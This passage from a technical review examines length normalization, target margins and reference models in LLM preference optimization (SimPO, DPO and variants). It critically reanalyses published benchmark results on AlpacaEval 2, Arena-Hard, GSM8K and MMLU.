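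The RMiPO ablation compares the method's adaptive margin with ordinary tuning of $\gamma$. The adaptive version scored 2.9 points higher on IFEval and 4.2 higher on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but only 0.4 higher in mathematics. The ablation does not list a run with the margin set to zero.

A target margin might harm performance on mathematics. Meng and colleagues found that most preference methods lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in at least one setting, and that SimPO sometimes did no better than DPO or did worse. Li and colleagues report that LMPO is also weak on this test. Meng and colleagues suggest that training may widen the reward gap without making the chosen response more likely. This matters most when two solutions differ by a single token, such as 4 instead of 5 at the end of a sum, because the correct solution can then lose probability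 along with the wrong one. Meng and colleagues also found that a larger $\gamma$ lowers the probability of chosen responses further, but they report the margin ablation only on chat benchmarks.

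## The same two changes added to DPO

In July 2024, after other researchers had asked whether DPO would benefit from the two changes, Meng and colleagues tested each of them on it. They kept the reference model and either divided each log-ratio by the answer's length or subtracted a constant margin from the reward gap. All figures are win rates in percent:

| Setting | Method | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
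|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-Base | DPO, length-normalized | 21.0 | 17.7 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Base | DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | DPO, length-normalized | 21.7 | 20.9 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | DPO with a margin | 23.0 | 24.6 | 14.7 |

On Mistral-Base, length normalization raised all three win rates by about 5 points or more, including the raw AlpacaEval rate, so the gain did not come from adjusting the scores for length. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered both AlpacaEval win rates by 4 to 5 points. The target margin made no difference on Mistral-Base. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered the length-controlled win rate by 3.8 points but hardly changed the raw rate, which suggests that answers got longer.

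Meng and colleagues attribute the two results for normalization to the data, which had a strong length bias only for Mistral-Base. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that chosen responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset in that setting, average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. On Meng and colleagues' account, DPO's reference model offsets length only partly, so a policy can still learn the length bias in the data, and normalization limits how much it does.

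This explains why normalization helped in one setting, but not why it hurt in the other. If both answers in a pair have $n$ tokens, length normalization divides both log-ratios by $n$, and the loss is exactly the DPO loss with $\beta/n$ in place of $\beta$. Normalization then has no length bias to correct, but it also does no harm if $\beta$ is chosen suitably. The drop on Mistral-Instruct must therefore come from a poor choice of $\beta$, from pairs whose answers differ in length even though the averages match, or from differences in answer length between prompts.

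### The reference model as a margin for each pair

Meng and colleagues suspect that the changes bring DPO little because its reference model already supplies a margin. Grouping the policy's terms and the reference model's terms separately gives DPO's reward gap as

$$\Delta = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \gamma_{\text{sum}}$$

$$\gamma_{\text{sum}} = \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

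The same regrouping works for length-normalized DPO. The policy's part becomes SimPO's reward gap, and the margin becomes

$$\gamma_{\text{avg}} = \beta\left(\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out this connection to SimPO in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, but leave $\beta$ out of the printed margin. Their runs used $\beta$ from 1 to 3.5, so omitting it would understate the margin by a factor of up to 3.5.

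In the earlier example, the policy's average log-probabilities are −1.0 for the 200-token chosen response and −1.2 for the 100-token rejected one. The reference model's are −1.02 and −1.19.

| Reward | Policy's gap | Margin from the reference model | Remaining gap $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, $\beta = 0.1$ | −8.0 | −8.5 | 0.5 |
| Averaged, $\beta = 2$ | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The summed margin is large and negative mainly because the chosen response is 100 tokens longer. If the labels were reversed, it would be +8.5. No single constant could replace both values, so SimPO depends heavily on averaging once it drops the reference model. The averaged margin contains only the reference model's preference per token.

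A margin of this kind requires the policy to improve on the reference model, but not necessarily to rank the pair correctly. When the reference model ranks the rejected response higher, the margin is negative, and the policy can satisfy it while still ranking that response higher. SimPO's margin is a positive constant, so the policy can satisfy it only by ranking the chosen response higher.

The regrouping also suggests why adding a constant margin does so little for DPO. DPO starts with a gap of zero for every pair, so the margin at first raises all the weights equally, and the optimizer largely cancels this uniform increase. Later, once the gaps have spread out, the margin starts to shift weight toward pairs that the policy has already learned. In SimPO, the gaps already differ between pairs at the first step, so the margin affects the pairs' relative weights from the start.

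Ahrabian and colleagues argue that a margin from the reference model concentrates training on easy pairs, whose answers the reference model already separates, and may therefore make length-normalized DPO less sensitive to wrong labels than SimPO. At the start of training, length-normalized DPO does put a larger share of its weight on easy pairs than SimPO does. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, SimPO gives a weight of 0.88 to a pair that the starting model misranks by 0.5 nats per token, and 0.50 to one that it ranks correctly by the same amount. Length-normalized DPO gives 0.50 to both. A competent starting model will often rank a mislabeled pair opposite to its label, so SimPO would give such pairs more weight. But it would also give more weight to the pairs from which the model has most to learn. Ahrabian and colleagues did not test the idea on data with known label errors.

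The Mistral results allow a rough check on the value of the reference model. Length-normalized DPO and SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ both average over tokens and have no constant margin, so apart from tuning they differ only in that DPO uses a reference model. On Mistral-Base, length-normalized DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO, 21.0% against 16.8%. On Mistral-Instruct its rate was much lower, 21.7% against 30.9%, and the difference in raw win rate was even larger. Either the reference model helped in one setting and greatly hurt performance in the other, or the length-normalized DPO run on Mistral-Instruct was badly tuned.

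### A derivation for averaged log-ratios

Dividing DPO's derived reward by response length would keep the two $\log Z(x)$ terms from canceling. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging earlier in the derivation. The paper uses averaging to be consistent with supervised fine-tuning, whose loss usually averages over tokens.

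They define an operator $F$ that replaces each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rescaled so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi_F(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}}{Z_F(x)}$$

They apply $F$ to the reference model, solve the usual RLHF problem with the result as the new reference, and look for the policy that $F$ would turn into that solution. Taking logarithms gives

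$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ collects all the normalizing constants. These depend only on the prompt, and no step divides them by an answer's length, so they cancel between the chosen and the rejected response. What remains is the loss of length-normalized DPO.

This shows that the loss is consistent with some objective, but not that the objective is sensible. The transformed reference model ranks answers by their average token probability. Random strings of tokens vastly outnumber meaningful answers, so they would take up almost all of the model's probability, which makes it an odd distribution to keep a policy close to.

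Multiplying the equation by $|y|$ gives a clearer picture of the policy that the loss aims for:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(|y|\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - c(x)\Big)\Big)$$

This is the solution of the ordinary RLHF problem for a reward of $|y|\,(r - \beta c)$, so the reward behind the labels acts as a rate per token, measured against a baseline for the prompt. If $\beta = 3$ and two answers both exceed the baseline by 0.03, the policy makes a 100-token answer 2.7 times as probable as the reference model does, and a 300-token answer 20 times as probable. If both fall short by 0.03, their probabilities are lower than the reference model's by the same factors. The policy therefore still depends on length, even though the loss uses an average. Grinsztajn and colleagues observed a trade-off in experiments between the length of the answers and their scores.

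### How division by length changes β

Preference pairs often contain answers of several hundred tokens, so dividing by length shrinks the rewards by a factor of hundreds. An experiment that adds the division without changing $\beta$ also changes the strength of regularization, so its result cannot be attributed to length alone.

If training has moved the log-ratios of two 300-token answers 30 nats apart in the right direction, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a reward gap of 3 and a pair weight of 0.05, so the pair has almost stopped affecting the policy. Dividing by length reduces the gap to 0.01 and raises the weight to 0.50, about what it was before training. Every pair then keeps nearly the same weight, which removes the weighting that DPO relies on for stability. Restoring the original behavior on this pair would require $\beta = 30$.

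Multiplying $\beta$ by the typical length corrects only the overall scale, because the effective $\beta$ still shrinks as answers get longer. Length normalization therefore holds the policy closer to the reference model on prompts with short answers than on prompts with long ones. This happens even when the two answers to each prompt are the same length, so it is separate from any preference for longer answers.

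One earlier experiment nearly separates the two effects. The averaged loss of Lu and colleagues multiplies by the pair's mean length, which cancels most of the variation between prompts and keeps the correction within each pair. On UltraFeedback it did no better than DPO, whereas ordinary length normalization gained 5.9 points on Mistral-Base with the same dataset. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is weak evidence, but part of the gain on Mistral-Base may have come from the change in regularization.

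Meng and colleagues give no $\beta$ for their normalized DPO runs, and their other results suggest that the choice matters. They found that a smaller $\beta$ could improve the length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base, and suggested that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile. In other settings, such as Llama 3 Instruct, a large $\beta$ worked better. A normalized run with $\beta = 2$ on 250-token answers would correspond to $\beta = 0.008$ in plain DPO, slightly below the range they searched. Weaker regularization alone could have helped the weak starting model and hurt the stronger one, the pattern Meng and colleagues attribute to the length of the training data. Their explanation may still be right, but these runs don't rule out a difference in tuning as the cause.

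### A search over settings on Phi-3 Medium

Ahrabian and colleagues avoided the problem of a single fixed $\beta$ by training many models. They arrived at length-normalized DPO independently of Meng and colleagues and for a different reason, which was that the variance of DPO's implicit reward grows with an answer's length. The variance does grow, but averaging overcorrects for it. If the log-ratios of individual tokens vary independently, the summed reward of a 400-token answer has twice the spread of that of a 100-token answer, but its averaged reward has half the spread. Dividing the summed reward by the square root of the length would make the spreads equal.

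They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model from 2024, on a filtered set of preference pairs about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from the HH dialogues. They combined several learning rates and one or three epochs with 5 values of $\beta$ for DPO, 6 for length-normalized DPO, and 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. The OpenAssistant reward model scored the answers, with no adjustment for length. These are the results of each method's best run:

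| Measure | DPO | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward score | 1.6 | 0.3% higher | 2.7% higher |
| Mean answer length | 119.8 tokens | 15.9% shorter | 22.9% shorter |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | 26.0% lower | 20.7% lower |

The best models were about equally good. In direct comparisons, length-normalized DPO beat DPO 49.5% of the time and lost 49.0%. SimPO was slightly ahead of both, but it had four times as many settings to choose from as length-normalized DPO, which gave it more chances of a lucky run.

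The main benefit of normalization here was that it made the policy's responses 16% shorter. They scored just as well with a judge that does not discount length, so the result does not depend on a length-controlled benchmark. It still relies on one small reward model, and Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones have surpassed it.

The divergence is lower partly because the answers are shorter, since the measure adds up differences over tokens. When divided by the mean answer length, the divergence is about 12% lower for length-normalized DPO than for DPO, and about 3% higher for SimPO than for DPO. This fits the expectation that a reference model limits how far the policy drifts.

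Ahrabian and colleagues stress that both averaged methods were less sensitive to their settings. When they compared each method's 75th-percentile run instead of its best, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3%. But they varied $\beta$ by a factor of 50 for DPO (0.01 to 0.5) and only 3.5 for length-normalized DPO (1.0 to 3.5). They widened each range until results leveled off or became erratic, yet the ranges still cover very different strengths of regularization. For 120-token answers, the range for length-normalized DPO corresponds to 0.008 to 0.029 in DPO, which includes only one of the five values they tried for DPO.

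The other four values penalize divergence more strongly. Ahrabian and colleagues report that many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model, as would happen if $\beta$ were too large. Someone who picks a value from the customary range is less likely to get poor results with the normalized loss, which is useful in practice, but the grid does not show that the loss itself is more tolerant of the same relative change in $\beta$.

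### Total reward and average reward

In a 2026 test by Huang and colleagues, the overall scale of $\beta$ is unlikely to be the problem. Their variant of DPO weights each token by its importance. To measure importance, they prompt the starting model to judge which of two answers is better, then use the attention from its one-token verdict to each token of the answers. The weights in an answer add up to one, and the loss multiplies the weighted log-ratio by the answer's length to keep the scale of ordinary DPO. Removing that factor gives a length-normalized version.

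They removed it for Llama 3 8B Instruct and raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0. This 400-fold increase roughly matches the average length of the training answers, about 360 tokens, so the typical strength of regularization hardly changed.

| Method | Length-controlled | Raw | MT-Bench score | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Token-weighted DPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
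| Token-weighted DPO, length-normalized | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.79 | 44.6% |

Normalization raised only the measure that adjusts for length. The raw win rate fell by 2.6 points, the MT-Bench score returned almost to DPO's level, and the Arena-Hard win rate fell by 7.5 points. Chosen responses in this dataset averaged 357 tokens and rejected ones 366, so the data had no general bias toward long responses for normalization to correct. As on Mistral-Instruct, normalization hurt performance where chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths, this time with $\beta$ at roughly the right size. However, Huang and colleagues mention only one value of $\beta$ for this version, and normalization still treats short and long answers differently.

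They speculate that the normalized loss departs from the original goal of reinforcement learning by maximizing the average reward per token at the expense of the answer's total reward.

The argument confuses two meanings of reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward is whatever score explains a judge's preferences between whole answers. It becomes a sum or an average over tokens only when a loss equates it with one. Like SimPO, length-normalized DPO trains the policy to favor the answer the judge preferred, even if that answer is worse per token. The formula for the resulting policy multiplies the Bradley-Terry reward, minus a baseline, by the answer's length. The normalized loss therefore does not simply replace a total with an average, which makes Huang and colleagues' explanation for the lower scores doubtful.

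Whether length should count toward the reward depends on the task. Malladi observes in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* that length is probably a spurious signal when the aim is to prevent harmful answers, but that longer answers may contain more useful information when the aim is to be helpful. Arena-Hard's technical questions are closer to the second case, and a model that writes less may leave out something the user needs. The judge may also just prefer longer answers, and an unadjusted win rate cannot separate this preference from a real difference in usefulness.

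### An ablation that reduces to supervised fine-tuning

The finding in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* that normalization improved general accuracy but not AlpacaEval 2 win rates says little about DPO. The experiment used a model of only 360 million parameters and a loss called MMPO. MMPO gives each answer a score $s$, the policy's log-probability plus a term computed from the reference model and a target margin, and adds up two losses. They simplify:

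$$-\log\big(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\big) - \log \sigma(s_w - s_l) = -s_w$$

This holds because $\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$ equals $s_w - \log(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l})$. Training cannot change the term from the reference model, so minimizing the loss only raises the log-probability of the chosen response. The published code therefore performs supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses, and the rejected ones have no effect. The margin and $\beta$ also have no effect, because they appear only in the fixed term. This would explain why the method seemed stable across values of $\beta$.

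The ablation thus compares summed and averaged log-probabilities in supervised fine-tuning. Another ablation in the paper removes the rescaling of the fixed term within each batch. This should have no effect, but the paper reports small changes in the results. Either differences of that size are due to chance, or the experiments used code that differs from the printed version.

### Components tested with a retuned β

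Zhao and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons on chat benchmarks. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and built preference pairs from its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, as Meng and colleagues had done. They trained each variant for three epochs and searched for a new $\beta$ when they added length normalization. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both judged the results on AlpacaEval 2:

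| Loss | GPT-4, length-controlled | GPT-4, raw | Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | Llama 3 70B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 42.3% | 57.8% | 58.0% |
| DPO with a margin | 41.7% | 39.9% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Length-normalized DPO | 44.3% | 42.4% | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Length-normalized DPO with a margin | 42.8% | 41.4% | 61.0% | 59.8% |
| Length-normalized DPO with a mixed reference | 47.5% | 45.9% | 61.9% | 58.1% |

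With $\beta$ retuned, normalization raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points with one judge and 3.6 with the other. The raw win rates rose by 0.1 and 1.0 points, less than their standard error of about 1.5. So the policy did as well as before with answers 10% shorter, much like the result on Phi-3 Medium. It showed no sign of the damage seen on Mistral-Instruct. Both this setting and the Mistral-Instruct one used the starting model's own answers as training data, which makes poor tuning a more likely cause of that damage, although the models and the labels also differed.

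Adding a margin to DPO again did not help. Zhao and colleagues tried several margins at the best $\beta$ for DPO, and performance fell steadily as the margin grew. Adding a margin to length-normalized DPO slightly lowered three of the four win rates.

They conclude that SimPO's margin works as a substitute for a reference model. Length-normalized DPO has exactly SimPO's loss when its reference is a hypothetical policy that prefers the chosen response in every pair by the same amount per token, $\gamma/\beta$. Meng and colleagues had used the same algebra in the other direction, to interpret DPO's reference model as a margin. No one could run the hypothetical policy, because its probabilities would have to depend on the preference labels.

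The idea does suggest a blend of the two. Zhao and colleagues multiply a power of the real reference model by a power of the imaginary one, which results in the margin

$$m = \alpha\,\gamma_{\text{avg}} + (1-\alpha)\,\gamma$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is length-normalized DPO, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is SimPO. For the worked pair, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the margin is $0.5 \times 0.34 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.67$. When $\gamma$ was tuned first with $\alpha = 0$, and $\alpha$ was tuned afterward, an intermediate $\alpha$ did better than either extreme.

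With GPT-4 as the judge, the blend added about 3 points to both win rates of length-normalized DPO. Adding a constant on top of the full reference margin had lowered them, so the benefit may come from weakening the reference model's influence rather than from the constant. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, however, there was almost no improvement, and the raw win rate fell by 0.9 points. The final version of the method also scales each pair's gap by a measure of the prompt's uncertainty. Removing the blend from that version lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 points under GPT-4 but raised it by 0.7 points under Llama 3 70B.

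Removing length normalization from the final version had a larger and more consistent effect. Llama 3 70B's length-controlled win rate fell by 6.5 points and its raw win rate by 1.7, in the same direction as the GPT-4 results given earlier. In these tests, normalization helped more when combined with the other components than when added to plain DPO, where it mainly shortened the answers.

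## SimPO's lead over DPO with and without length control

SimPO's reputation rests on how the whole method performed against DPO. Meng and colleagues published six comparisons of the two in 2024. SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in all six, by 3.8 to 6.4 points, while its lead in raw win rate ranged from 0 to 9.9 points. With the weaker starting models, SimPO produced longer answers than DPO and had higher win rates with and without length control. With the stronger models, it produced shorter answers, and its lead was clear only with length control.

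### How AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length

AlpacaEval 2's judge and baseline are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois and colleagues then fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's probability $q$ from three terms:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{A_m}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi_m\, g_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

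The constant $A_m$ is the model's general strength against the baseline. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the judge for this model. Because $\tanh$ levels off, a huge difference in length counts little more than a large one. The last term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline.

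The difficulties $g_x$ come from one regression over all the models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a new model leaves the older scores unchanged. The final step sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining prediction over the instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(A_m + \psi_m\, g_x)\big]$$

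Suppose that $A_m = -0.2$, $\phi_m = 0.6$ and $g_x = 0$, and that the model's answer is shorter than the baseline's by half a standard deviation. The length term is then −0.28, and the predicted chance of winning is 38%. The adjustment removes that term, which raises the prediction by 7 points to 45%. It usually raises the win rates of models whose answers average fewer characters than the baseline's 2,049 and lowers those of models that write more.

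Dubois and colleagues checked the result against human judgment using Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 with raw win rates to 0.98 with length-controlled ones. The bootstrap p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so chance could explain it. Two cruder corrections did almost as well. Dividing the raw win rate by a function of the length difference gave 0.96, and averaging separately over longer and shorter answers gave 0.95.

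### What the adjustment cannot show

The regression only estimates how a model's chance of winning varies with the length of its answers, which are not rewritten to equal length. A model may write longer answers when it has more to say, in which case the length term would remove some quality too. The experiments in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* support this concern. They indicate that length influences judges through the amount of information in an answer, which users may well want. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one would like to compare answers as if they were equally long.

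"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also tests an extreme case, in which most of GPT-4's answers were cut to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because nearly all the bad answers were short, an unrestricted regression attributed their losses to length and estimated a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A mild penalty on $\phi_m$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

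Even after the length adjustment, a model can score lower for being brief if it leaves out content that would raise the judge's rating. Claude 2.1 had a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% when told to be concise, 25.3% with its usual answers, and 30.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Mixtral, an open model, stayed between 23.0% and 23.7% whatever the instruction.

Length control also leaves the judge's other preferences in place. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that model judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. *From Lists to Emojis* points out that models can climb AlpacaEval's rankings by exploiting judges' biases.

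By 2026, AlpacaEval seems to have been used mainly in research on preference training. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0* lists results from January 2026 for SimPO, DPO and the newer method GANPO. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes a current suite of tests for leading models, does not list AlpacaEval among its current or retired evaluations. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has remained in wider use. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that it was still ranking new models every week in November 2026.

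### The lead on each scale

Each cell gives SimPO's result first, then DPO's. Win rates are percentages, and lengths are average characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | Length | SimPO's length relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 21.5 / 15.1 | 20.8 / 12.5 | 16.6 / 10.4 | 1,868 / 1,477 | +26% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 / 26.8 | 34.8 / 24.9 | 21.0 / 16.3 | 2,193 / 1,808 | +21% |
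| Llama-3-Base | 22.0 / 18.2 | 20.3 / 15.5 | 23.4 / 15.9 | 1,795 / 1,585 | +13% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7 / 40.3 | 40.5 / 37.9 | 33.8 / 32.6 | 1,825 / 1,883 | −3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 53.7 / 48.2 | 47.5 / 47.5 | 36.5 / 35.2 | 1,777 / 2,000 | −11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.4 / 67.8 | 65.9 / 65.4 | 59.1 / 58.9 | 1,833 / 2,016 | −9% |

For the first four rows, Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points, about what sampling 805 instructions would produce. If the two results in each row are treated as independent, the uncertainty of their difference is 1.6 to 2.0 points. SimPO's raw lead is more than five times that uncertainty on both Mistral models, about three times on Llama-3-Base, and only 1.3 times on Llama-3-Instruct. Its length-controlled leads are roughly two to four times the uncertainty. The true uncertainty should be smaller because the models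 trained with each method answered the same instructions, but the standard deviations leave out any variation between training runs.

On Mistral-Base, SimPO led DPO on every chat measure except MT-Bench, where the two were nearly tied (7.3 each with GPT-4 as the judge, 6.0 against 5.9 with GPT-4 Turbo). Length control reduced SimPO's AlpacaEval lead from 8.3 points to 6.4, so the regression attributes about a quarter of the raw lead to longer answers. It attributes almost half to them on Mistral-Instruct and about a fifth on Llama-3-Base. Length control cannot explain SimPO's success in these three settings, because it made the lead smaller in all of them. SimPO also did not make the models more concise than DPO did there.

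The unadjusted Arena-Hard results are consistent with this, as the 95% confidence intervals of SimPO and DPO do not overlap in the same three settings. Meng and colleagues describe SimPO's Arena-Hard answers as only about 5% longer than DPO's, but by their figures the answers were 11% longer on Mistral-Base, 4% longer on Mistral-Instruct, 25% longer on Llama-3-Base and 5% shorter on Llama-3-Instruct. SimPO's largest Arena-Hard lead, 7.5 points, was on Llama-3-Base, where its answers were longest relative to DPO's, so length may explain part of the lead. Length is unlikely to explain all of it, because CPO's answers on Mistral-Base averaged 823 tokens to DPO's 628, yet CPO won fewer comparisons.

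Results on the stronger models are quite different. In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with preference labels from a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. SimPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, so SimPO's 5.5-point length-controlled lead comes entirely from the length adjustment. The adjustment added 6.2 points to the win rate of SimPO, whose answers were 272 characters shorter than the baseline's, and 0.7 points to that of DPO, whose answers were 49 characters shorter.

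The significance of SimPO's length-controlled lead depends on why the judge favors long answers. If it favors length itself, SimPO matched DPO without length control despite being at a disadvantage for its shorter answers. If it favors useful detail, the raw tie is the better summary, and SimPO's advantage is that its answers convey as much as DPO's in 11% fewer characters. Meng and colleagues attribute the lead to shorter answers.

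The better labels mattered more than the choice between DPO and SimPO, raising DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points and its raw win rate by 9.6. DPO with the better labels beat SimPO with the older ones on all three win rates in the table. With the better labels, even IPO matched SimPO on Arena-Hard, 36.6% to 36.5%. Meng and colleagues conclude that differences between methods shrink as the starting model and the data improve.

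On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO led DPO by 4.6 points in length-controlled win rate and by 0.2 on Arena-Hard. They didn't report DPO's raw AlpacaEval win rate in that comparison, but Meng, Xia and Chen give it as 65.4% in their *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, half a point below SimPO's. Meng and colleagues say that SimPO made the model better than DPO did at following instructions, but only the length-controlled rate clearly supports this. At the two other learning rates they tried, SimPO scored 58.3% on Arena-Hard, below DPO's 58.9%.

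The model card contains some evidence in favor of SimPO's brevity that does not depend on a judge's taste. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both Gemma models scored 72.2%, but SimPO's answers were 29% shorter than DPO's. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, SimPO scored 88.0% and DPO 88.5%, and SimPO's solutions were 13% shorter. DPO's extra text therefore added almost no accuracy, at least on questions with checkable answers. This makes it more plausible that SimPO's shorter chat answers also left out unnecessary words rather than content.

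### Does a higher adjusted rate mean less exploitation of length?

Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO barely exploits length because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. But for Mistral-Instruct, they report a length-controlled win rate of 32.1%, which is lower than the raw rate of 34.8%.

The comparison would be a poor test even without the exception. In their results, every model whose answers averaged fewer than 1,950 characters scored higher after the adjustment, and every model above 2,050 scored lower. The sign of the difference therefore shows little more than whether a model's answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, which average 2,049 characters. DPO passes the test in all six comparisons, so by this standard it exploits length less than SimPO.

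Comparing each method with its starting model is more informative:

| Starting model | Length before training | Change with SimPO | Change with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | +104% | +62% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | +31% | +8% |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | +66% | +46% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | −5% | −2% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 1,920 | −7% | +4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,571 | +17% | +28% |

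SimPO doubled the length of Mistral-Base's answers, even though its reward averages over tokens. Some of that growth was probably useful, because the original answers were less than half as long as the baseline's and rarely beat them. Still, the claim that SimPO does not significantly lengthen answers holds only for the Llama-3-Instruct runs. Answers grew most on the two Base models, but they also grew by almost a third on Mistral-Instruct, where the chosen and rejected training responses were similar in length.

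### Tuning effort

Meng and colleagues searched three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO. They also tried four learning rates for each method. If they ran every combination, SimPO had 48 settings and DPO had 12.

Luck alone would give the larger search only a small advantage. If all settings were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.7 points on average. A larger grid is also more likely to contain a setting that is actually better, and that advantage is harder to estimate. R-DPO also had 48 settings, yet its length-controlled lead over DPO never exceeded 2.3 points. But its smallest penalty was 0.05 per token, which is severe for answers of several hundred tokens, and much of its grid may therefore have been useless.

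For the run with better labels, the SimPO paper uses $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, which are outside its search grid for SimPO. It reports no wider search for DPO. The choice of sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base did favor DPO, because the paper tried five temperatures with the DPO model and then used the best one for every method.

It is unclear which metric Meng and colleagues used to choose the final settings. They say that they tuned each baseline thoroughly and report the best performance, but they name neither a selection metric nor a separate set of prompts for tuning. For Gemma, they relied on automated metrics throughout development. Their plots of the effects of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ show the length-controlled win rate. If they also used that rate in the main search, they tuned and tested on the same 805 instructions, and the published scores are somewhat too high. The raw win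 rates would then come from models chosen for their length-controlled win rates.

A thorough search also cancels SimPO's savings in training time. A SimPO run takes about 20% less time than a standard DPO run because it uses no reference model, but 48 SimPO runs still take more than three times as long as 12 DPO runs. *SimPER* (2025) describes the need to tune SimPO for each model as a serious obstacle, because developers can seldom repeat a large training run many times.

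DPO's results also vary a great deal between studies. In the January 2026 results that Wizwand lists for Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO leads DPO by 10 points in raw win rate (44.1% to 33.9%) and by 16 points after length control (48.3% to 32.3%). SimPO's rates are within the range that Meng and colleagues obtained on that model, but DPO's are well below the DPO rates they obtained. This suggests that the size of SimPO's lead depends heavily on how well the DPO run was set up.

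### What a high learning rate costs

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users told them that performance had dropped on tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. They responded by training Llama-3-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
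| SimPO, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ raised the win rate by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by almost 20. SimPO beat DPO's win rate of 48.2% only at the highest learning rate. At the middle rate, which preserved nearly all of the model's ability in mathematics, SimPO trailed DPO by 3.6 points.

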